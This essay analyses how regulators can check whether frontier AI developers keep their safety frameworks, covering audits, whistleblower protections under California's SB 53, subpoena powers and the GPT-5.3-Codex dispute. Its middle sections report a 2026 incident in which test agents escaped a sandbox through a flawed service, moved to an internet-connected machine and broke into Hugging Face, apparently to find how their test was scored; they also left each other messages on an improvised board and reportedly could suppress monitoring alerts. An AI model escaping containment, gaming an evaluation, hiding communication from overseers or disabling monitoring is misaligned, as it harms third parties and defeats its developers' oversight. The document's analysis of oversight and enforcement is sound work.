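An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions for a complaint combine. Suppose 1,000 firms have certified that they follow a set of rules, and 20% of them are in breach. Outsiders can see 10% of the breaches, perhaps because those show up on a website, and somebody reports 20% of the visible ones.

That makes 200 breaches, of which 20 are visible and four lead to a complaint. Suppose the regulator instead audits 50 firms chosen at random. One firm in five is in breach, so the regulator should expect to find about ten breaches.

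| | Waiting for complaints | Auditing 50 firms at random |
|---|---|---|
| Firms investigated | 4 | 50 |
| Breaches found | 4 | 10 |
| Breaches missed | 196 | 190 |
| Investigations per breach found | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of catching a breach that outsiders can't see | 0% | 5% |

The comparison assumes that every complaint is true and that auditors recognise every breach at the firms they visit. If they recognised only half, they would find five, which is barely better than waiting for complaints.

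McCubbins and Schwartz were right that relying on complaints costs less than auditing. Each complaint leads to a breach, while four out of five audits are of firms that have done nothing wrong. If the regulator could afford only ten audits, it would expect to find two breaches and would do better to wait for complaints.

The bigger problem is that a firm whose breach is invisible from outside has no chance of being caught through complaints, however long the regulator waits. It does have a 5% chance of being audited. Even if outsiders reported every breach they could see, the regulator would receive 20 complaints and still know nothing about the other 180 breaches.

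Insiders can report breaches that outsiders can't see. If employees at the 180 firms with hidden breaches reported one breach in ten, the regulator would hear about 18 more, which is more than the 50 audits would uncover. A good channel for whistleblowers may therefore be more useful than a modest programme of random audits, provided people use it.

### Who could know about a skipped test

Larkmoor's staff are the people most likely to report that the company tested its model in March but kept training it until April. The engineers who ran the tests know the dates and can read what the company promised in its framework. But they may own shares in Larkmoor and hope to work in a small industry for another 20 years. If only four people knew both dates, an anonymous letter mentioning the dates would give its author little protection, just as an anonymous complaint would give a nanny little protection.

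Some developers invite outside evaluators to test models before release. These evaluators know which version they received and what it could do, but they may not know that training continued afterwards. An evaluator that does find out may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and it depends on Larkmoor's goodwill for access to the next model.

Rival developers have the expertise and a strong motive to complain. They might notice that the released model is better at biology than Larkmoor's report suggests, or hear about the missing tests from an engineer they have just hired. But a rival also gains from a false accusation, which is the problem Lupia and McCubbins describe. It may also keep quiet if it has skipped tests itself. A regulator could still use a rival's tip if the tip contained details it could check, such as two dates.

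Victims come forward only after the harm has happened, and only if they can trace it. A company can notice a break-in to its own computers, as the model-sharing platform Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. But a person made ill by a biological weapon would not know whether a chatbot had helped to create it. Even if the police found out, she would not know that Larkmoor had skipped a test in April.

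Watchdog groups look for contradictions in what companies publish. One such group, the Midas Project, has filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI broke its own framework. These groups can check only what a company chooses or is required to publish. Larkmoor's report doesn't give the date of its tests, so a careful reader would find nothing wrong with it. A company that published the date would be much easier to accuse. Complaints could therefore cluster around the developers that publish the most detail, just as they cluster in industries where workers feel able to speak up.

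If Larkmoor used the model only internally, even fewer people would know enough to complain. Rivals and watchdog groups would have no model to examine and possibly no report to read. That would leave the staff, and perhaps an evaluator if Larkmoor had invited one.

### Whistleblowers under SB 53

California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Its contracts and policies can't forbid such reports either. Because the act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, an employee who reports that Larkmoor skipped a promised test is reporting a violation, even if nobody was in danger.

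The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to newspapers. If the company fires the employee and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

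Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must tell their officers and directors about these reports at least quarterly, except for any who are accused. These rules make it harder for Larkmoor's managers to suppress a complaint, but the company still decides what to do about it.

A covered employee under SB 53 is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who ran Larkmoor's biology tests clearly qualifies. An engineer who worked on the extra three weeks of training may not, even though she knows firsthand that the model changed. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect her, since it covers employees in any job who report violations of a statute to the government. Outside evaluators and contractors are not employees, so SB 53 doesn't protect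 them.

The act also does more to reduce the risks of reporting than to increase the benefits, since it offers no reward. Some risk remains, because a court can't easily restore an employee's reputation for discretion. The wage surveys give reason for caution about how much a legal ban on retaliation achieves by itself. American wage law has long prohibited employers from punishing workers who complain, yet very few of them go to the government.

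New York's RAISE Act has no such protections, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

### Incidents that developers must report

SB 53 also requires frontier developers of any size to report their own critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

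Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents in California:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

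Larkmoor's skipped test is none of these, so the company has broken its promise but has no incident to report. Even if a thief copied its model's weights, SB 53 would not require an incident report until the theft led to someone's death or injury. Only the rule on deceptive models can apply before anyone is hurt, and it depends on the developer monitoring its models well enough to notice the deception.

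The deadlines for reporting incidents run from discovery, which gives an unscrupulous company a reason not to look hard for them. Incident reports are also of limited use for finding breaches of a framework, since a company can follow its framework and still have an incident, or ignore it for years without one. They are most useful as a reason to start asking questions. Once Larkmoor reports that its model has helped someone make a weapon, the attorney general has reason to ask when the company last tested the model.

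SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The reports don't depend on a complaint, but the information still comes from the company, so the office is relying on another form of self-attestation.

### An industry small enough to check

The argument for fire alarms depends heavily on there being too much to inspect. Congress can't review everything that hundreds of agencies do, and California can't send an inspector to every restaurant. Frontier AI is different because it has so few developers. METR's comparison of safety frameworks covered twelve companies. If each released ten models a year, a regulator would have 120 releases to examine, whereas EU market surveillance authorities checked about 46,000 products in 2024.

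A regulator could therefore check every frontier developer rather than a sample. In the worked example, that would be like auditing all 1,000 firms, so the regulator could find even breaches that no outsider could see.

Checking an AI developer's attestation would cost far more than testing the wires on Christmas lights. The regulator would need people who understand how developers train and test models, and developers can pay them much more than a government can. Inspectors who visit the same twelve companies every year may also grow too friendly with them, particularly if they hope to work there later. Bank supervisors face the same problems, but they still examine large banks continuously instead of waiting for customers to complain. The checks would cost little compared with what developers spend on training.

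Complaints would still be useful under such a system. An inspector who visits Larkmoor in June sees whatever records it has kept, while an engineer who was there in April can tell her which ones to ask for. The regulator would learn little from visiting all twelve companies if each could choose which logs to show.

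## What a regulator can compel a company to show

A regulator can learn from an engineer's tip which of Larkmoor's records to ask for, but Larkmoor may refuse to hand them over. The outcome then depends on the regulator's power to compel disclosure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used his subpoena power on a real developer, OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November 2026 and alleged, among other things, that it had answered his subpoenas with little more than public material.

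### Six forms of access

The table ranks the ways a regulator can learn about a developer, from weakest to strongest. A method is stronger when the developer has less control over what the regulator sees.

| Form of access | What the regulator gets | A false claim it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whatever the company chooses or has to publish | "We have published a safety framework" |
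| Voluntary briefings | Answers to questions the company is willing to discuss | A claim that its own staff contradict when asked |
| Document demands | Test logs, emails, records of approvals | "We tested the version we released" |
| Sworn answers | Things nobody wrote down, with penalties for lying | "Nobody knew that training had continued" |
| Site inspection | Records and systems in their actual state | "Two people must approve any access to the model's weights" |
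| Testing of the model | The model's abilities, as the regulator measures them | "The model falls short of our threshold" |

Anyone can work from published documents. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a model release in February 2026, which OpenAI disputes. An outside group can go no further than such an accusation if the company disagrees.

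A briefing lets the regulator ask questions, but the company picks the speakers and the subjects. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta was encouraged by a talk about children's safety with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Such talks can get a problem fixed quickly, but they are poor evidence that a company does what it says, because the official leaves without any records to check.

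A document demand would probably be enough to catch Larkmoor, whose test logs end in March and whose training logs end in April. But Larkmoor's lawyers would search its files and decide which ones fall within the demand. Sworn testimony can help fill gaps in the files. The safety chief may have discussed the missing tests only in conversation, and she risks prosecution if she lies about it under oath. Her answers would also bear on whether she acted in good faith.

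An on-site inspector can see whether a security setting is switched on, which a written policy can't show. Testing the model goes further, because the regulator no longer depends on the company's measurements. But two dated log files would be more useful for checking Larkmoor's claim about its procedure than a month of testing the model.

### What American regulators can demand

California's Government Code lets the attorney general subpoena documents and witnesses, and send written questions, before he files a lawsuit. Each demand must be reasonably specific and relevant to something he is authorised to investigate. If the company doesn't comply, he must ask a court to order it to, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. SB 53 lets him sue a company that breaks its own framework, but it gives him no inspectors and no right to test a model.

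California Attorney General Rob Bonta has other ways to apply pressure. In December 2024, his office wrote to OpenAI asking about its plan to become a for-profit company, the assets it meant to transfer and their value. KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) reported that the letter set a deadline of 8 January and that the office would not say whether OpenAI had met it. The investigation lasted about a year and a half and involved extensive negotiations, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). It ended in October 2025, when OpenAI signed an agreement on safety and governance. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted Bonta not to oppose its new structure. A company that has already released its model and needs nothing from him has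 less to gain by answering quickly.

The FTC can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The recipient can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw it, and the FTC must go to federal court to enforce it. In 2023 the agency used one to ask OpenAI about its training data, its testing and its handling of false statements about people.

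Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is better suited to finding breaches that nobody has complained about. It lets the agency order companies to file special reports, under oath if it wishes, without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to report how they tested for harm to children. It could similarly ask frontier developers for the date of the last biology test on each released model. However, the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more companies. Sending them to all twelve companies in METR's comparison of safety frameworks would normally require that clearance.

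On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation that included Anthropic and OpenAI. This could become the most important use yet of compulsory powers over AI developers, since it covers companies that have had no public accident. But the FTC keeps most of its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard it is pressing the companies or whether it has asked about their safety frameworks.

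New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality, and will be able to use that general power once the RAISE Act's duties begin in January 2027. Illinois' consumer fraud law is slightly broader. It allows the attorney general to require written statements under oath, question people under oath and examine "merchandise", which the law defines to include intangible things and services. An AI model might well qualify, though the definition was written long before such models existed.

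### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require providers to hand over the technical documentation the Act makes them keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request.

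The Commission can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

| Authority | Documents | Answers | Premises | The model |
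|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Subpoena | Testimony under oath | No routine right of entry | No express power before suing |
| FTC | Investigative demand or special report | Under oath | No routine right of entry | No express power before suing |
| New York attorney general | Subpoena | Testimony under oath | No routine right of entry | No express power before suing |
| Illinois attorney general | Written demand | Statements and testimony under oath | No routine right of entry | May examine "merchandise" |
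| European Commission | Formal request | In writing, with fines for false answers | No inspection power in the rules for general-purpose models | Evaluation, including source code |

The Commission is therefore best placed to show that a model is more dangerous than its developer claims, while American authorities are better placed to find out who knew about a skipped test. Neither can visit a company's premises unannounced, as a product inspector can.

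The Commission's powers are further limited because providers of models that were already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is also unclear how far the Commission could go in demanding access to a model that a company has not yet placed on the market. The power is only a few months old, so there is little precedent.

### Access that depends on consent

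Government AI institutes sometimes have more access to a model than any regulator does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arrangements with five developers that let it test a model's abilities directly, which is the strongest form of access in the ranking above.

However, a developer can decline such an arrangement or let it lapse, and the institute can't fine it. The developer also decides which version to send, so an institute could test Larkmoor's March version and never see the one Larkmoor released. An institute usually tests what a model can do, so it may never check whether the developer kept its promises.

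Passing the institute's findings to prosecutors would make the findings more useful for enforcement, but developers might then stop volunteering. A regulator with compulsory powers doesn't depend on their voluntary cooperation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The California case began with an accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to get an accurate measurement. It kept the models in a "sandbox", an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries.

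The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. They used it to gain wider permissions, then moved across OpenAI's research computers to one connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's early account, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

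The attack lasted about two and a half days. Some 700 agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) performed more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that an OpenAI team had already noticed in May that agents in separate sandboxes were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, but that the team did not understand what this meant. The agents' activity later crashed the service they were using, and the board's contents were lost when OpenAI rebuilt the service.

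KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack because nobody had died or been hurt, the damage was not catastrophic, and the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The last reason is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI could still have argued that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the rule on deceptive models also requires.

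The state learned about the attack because the victim was a technology company that could detect an intrusion and chose to disclose it. If the agents had broken into a small firm with no security staff, there might have been no case.

### From an investigation to a lawsuit in eleven weeks

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models. The announcement also asked anyone with information to contact the office. Other states may have subpoenaed OpenAI earlier, since Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* called California the latest to do so.

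OpenAI said at the time it would provide information about the attack and its response, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. Companies often take months to search and hand over large sets of documents, so OpenAI could reasonably say he gave it little time. But the complaint refers to more than one subpoena and alleges obstruction rather than delay.

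Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has filed over the cyberattacks. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

### What California alleges

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. California argues that OpenAI's testing put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

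The caption does not cite SB 53, but the case could still involve the act, because a claim under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of another statute.

Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's public assurances. The state says OpenAI misleadingly told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to hold them. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

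These assurances are more like Larkmoor's sentence than a slogan, because records could show whether anyone was watching the agents on a given day. But "strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's paraphrases, and a court will look at the words OpenAI actually used and at what a reasonable reader takes "monitoring" to mean. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A company could therefore say truthfully that it monitored every agent even if no person was watching.

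After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

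The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is the closest the complaint comes to alleging that OpenAI broke a safety framework, but the passage does not name the policies. They could be OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its security rules or instructions that only its staff have seen. Breaking an internal policy isn't unlawful by itself. Proof of a breach would help the state mainly by showing that what OpenAI told the public was untrue, even if the policy was never published.

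California also says OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Some agents allegedly attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

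International Business Times UK cautions that OpenAI reported these 80 cases itself and that they should not be read as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved only an agent visiting a website it was supposed to avoid. The count also depends on how carefully a company looks. A developer that kept no logs, for example, could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents. The figure damages OpenAI mostly because it contrasts with what the company had told the public.

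The state says that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents only in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that, according to Bonta's office, detailed questions about the attacks remain unanswered.

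If this account is right, the investigation obtained one important number that the public did not have, but very few of the records behind it. The state can publicize the number, but to prove that a particular assurance was false, it needs to know what happened in each incident, who found out and when, and what OpenAI was telling the public at that time.

The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If a company withholds its records, its employees are the obvious alternative source. Bonta's office repeated its appeal for information when it announced the suit.

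The state makes all these allegations on "information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that it believes them to be true without claiming first-hand knowledge. Florida used similar wording in a separate consumer protection suit against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena in April 2026, after a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT before a mass shooting. In the complaint that followed, the attorney general's office claimed personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. Lawyers plead cautiously, so this wording doesn't prove that either state lacks evidence.

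### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. That is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

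The problem is not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. Bonta told a conference in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's assurances true, and they could help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

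OpenAI's openness since July is a better point in its favour. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promises to err on the side of transparency when unsure whether an incident matters. California's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers may conclude that silence is safer, unless regulators can also get the records of companies that disclose nothing.

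No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November but reported no new step in the case, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Suing gives the state stronger tools. In a California civil case, each side can question the other's witnesses under oath and ask to inspect, test or sample the other's documents and electronic data. Bonta's lawyers could ask to examine the sandbox or run the models. OpenAI would certainly object, and a judge could limit the request or keep the results confidential. Still, the lawsuit may give the state more access to the models than its subpoenas did.

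### The letter from 15 states

Before California sued, a coalition of 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the members, including Florida and Texas but not California. The attorneys general said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They wanted the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show it could test safely, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct from retaliation.

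As the office describes it, the letter asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, data and communications, not to hand them over, though the office calls this a demand for transparency. Preservation still matters because a company that destroys records after such a warning risks penalties in court, and a judge may let a jury assume the records were unfavourable. If Not For Private Gain's account is accurate, OpenAI had already wiped the agents' message board while repairing a crashed service, before any regulator knew the board existed.

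The other suits against OpenAI mostly concern different harms. At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. In November, a few days before California filed, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The nonprofits are private parties and can't issue investigative subpoenas before suing, so they would have to defeat OpenAI's likely motion to dismiss before obtaining many of its records.

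### Why a legal power may yield little

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in violation of the First. The American Bazaar reported that a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, thinks xAI's arguments could reappear in challenges to other transparency laws. The trade secret argument should be weaker against a subpoena, since officials can read test logs without publishing them. A company may still spend months negotiating over who can see the logs and what it can black out.

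Legal privilege can be more of an obstacle. A company can generally keep communications seeking legal advice confidential, even from a regulator. OpenAI relies on its own legal and compliance reviews to check that it follows its Frontier Governance Framework, so some of the most revealing assessments may be in lawyers' files. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, though. Larkmoor could withhold its lawyer's memo about the skipped test, but it would still have to give the date of the last test it ran.

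Delay favours the company. Suppose a regulator demands Larkmoor's logs in June and the company objects in July. A court orders it to comply in November, and Larkmoor appeals. By the time the regulator reads the logs, Larkmoor may have replaced the model twice. The regulator can still seek a penalty, but it can no longer keep the untested model off the market.

Regulators have a harder time getting records from foreign developers. An American state must convince a court that it has jurisdiction over the company, and may then need a foreign court's help to obtain the records. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval, so a Chinese developer might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe who must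 supply documents on request. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale there, which gives a company that wants European customers a reason to comply.

A regulator that gets everything it asks for still needs people who can understand the material. Eight lawyers appear under Bonta's name on the front of California's complaint. The agents performed more than 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, which was one of more than 80 incidents. A reviewer who spent one minute on each action would need about 35 eight-hour days. Software can do much of the sorting, but someone has to decide whether an odd entry is a harmless error or a sign that an agent has found a way out. OpenAI's own engineers saw the message board in May and did not realise what it was.

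## Proving that a company broke its own framework

Suppose Larkmoor hands over every log the regulator asks for, and nobody disputes that the biology tests ended in March and the training ended in April. The regulator still has to show that the company's framework called for another test in between. In an American civil case, it generally has to show only that a breach is more likely than not. That low standard of proof helps the regulator establish facts, such as dates, but helps much less in an argument over the meaning of a sentence the company wrote.

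### Who decides what the framework means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, leaves many of these decisions to the company. It covers, among other releases, small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The group also assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it reviews proposed changes to the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject their advice and can decide without them, although the company's board may reverse a decision.

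Every company has to apply rules to itself, such as when it works out its taxes, but Larkmoor also wrote the rules in its framework. The regulator would therefore have to prove that the text did not leave the safety chief free to treat three more weeks of training as insignificant, which is much harder than proving that nobody ran a test.

### Checkable promises and matters of judgement

OpenAI now designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53. An outsider could check some of the promises in it, but others depend almost entirely on the company's judgement.

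| OpenAI's commitment | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|
| To publish details of its risk assessments "when a model launches" | A launch without a report |
| To list material changes in a changelog "published within 30 days of the update" | A materially changed text and no changelog entry on day 31 |
| To assess the framework at least once every 12 months | No assessment on file after a year |
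| To implement "appropriate safety mitigations" | Evidence that the mitigations were plainly inadequate for the risk |
| That it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing, because this is only a permission |

Anyone can check on launch day whether a company has published the report it promised, but the company can keep that promise by publishing a poor report on time. The promise of "appropriate" mitigations is harder to check, and it concerns whether the model is safe to release. The commitments that matter most for safety therefore tend to be the hardest to enforce.

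Companies have a legitimate reason not to commit to specific safeguards in their frameworks. Nobody knows exactly which safeguards next year's models will need, and a fixed list could oblige a developer to keep using a method that no longer works. But a company could leave the method open and still specify how well it has to perform, for example by promising to block 99% of a fixed set of attacks. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no such level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

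A numerical threshold helps only if it is clear which models it applies to. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) presents the Midas Project's account of one case, involving xAI. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks such cases. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI could not plausibly dispute the score, but it replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

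### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating, but applied it as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations and OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

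Within a week, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that a High rating required, and of breaking SB 53 as a result. These safeguards protect against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI did put in place separate safeguards against customers who misuse a model.

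The dispute is about "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.

| Question | Wording in April 2025 | OpenAI's reading in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does a High cyber rating require misalignment safeguards? | "for large-scale internal deployment" | Only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
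| Where does long-range autonomy come in? | In the column describing the risk | In the condition for the safeguards |
| How could OpenAI show that a model lacks it? | Evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously | Proxy tests, because it had no robust evaluations yet |

OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the proxy tests. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that conclusion.

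Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

### Which reading is better

The critics can point to the table of requirements for each rating in OpenAI's framework. In the row for High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires misalignment protections for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. The equivalent row for biology has no such requirement. OpenAI appears to have thought that a model good at hacking posed a special danger inside the company because it might break through the controls meant to contain it.

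OpenAI's reading has some support too. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the neighbouring column. That column lists the risk that a model will escape OpenAI's controls, and the sentence describing it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the risk arises only when both capabilities are present, it makes sense to require the safeguard only then.

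A second table in the framework complicates this argument. It lists long-range autonomy as a research category, an area that OpenAI was still learning to measure, and proposes a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is also High in any tracked category. On OpenAI's reading, the separate requirement in the cyber row adds little to that proposal. The critics' reading gives the requirement a clearer purpose, so it seems better to me, but not by enough to predict how a court would decide.

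A judge might hesitate to penalise a company for misreading part of its safety framework that could reasonably be read in more than one way. California courts sometimes interpret unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them, but a safety framework isn't a contract.

Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI had a way to comply. An appendix to the framework lists claims that can justify calling a misalignment risk sufficiently minimised, and one of them is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Both readings therefore lead to the same factual question of whether OpenAI had good enough grounds to say that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

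The evidence in the system card is mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on hacking scenarios that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of them. That is decent evidence for OpenAI, because its definition of long-range autonomy is demanding. But the model also passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government institute also saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis.

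OpenAI treated uncertainty about cyber capability and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy, but concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement that the model did not have it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked this autonomy. The framework did not make clear which way to resolve such a doubt, and that gap may help OpenAI more than the disputed phrase does.

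OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for five months. It acknowledged that the monitoring worked only after the fact, and so would not have counted as adequate protection in a formal report on internal deployment risks. If the critics are right about the rule and the evidence on autonomy was too weak, this admission would help prove the breach.

### What an investigator would look for

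An investigator would want the drafts and emails from early 2025, when OpenAI wrote the clause. If staff had been preparing misalignment safeguards for the first model with a High cyber rating, regardless of its autonomy, OpenAI's account of what it meant by the clause would look weak. An old draft that explicitly stated the autonomy condition would greatly help OpenAI.

The investigator would also need the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, to see whether it considered autonomy before the release and what evidence it had. The company's usage records would show when staff began using the model and how many of them did. The number matters because the clause applies only to "large-scale" internal deployment, which the framework doesn't define.

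A prosecutor would also have to establish which document SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow in February, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. Nolan's February report treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under the law.

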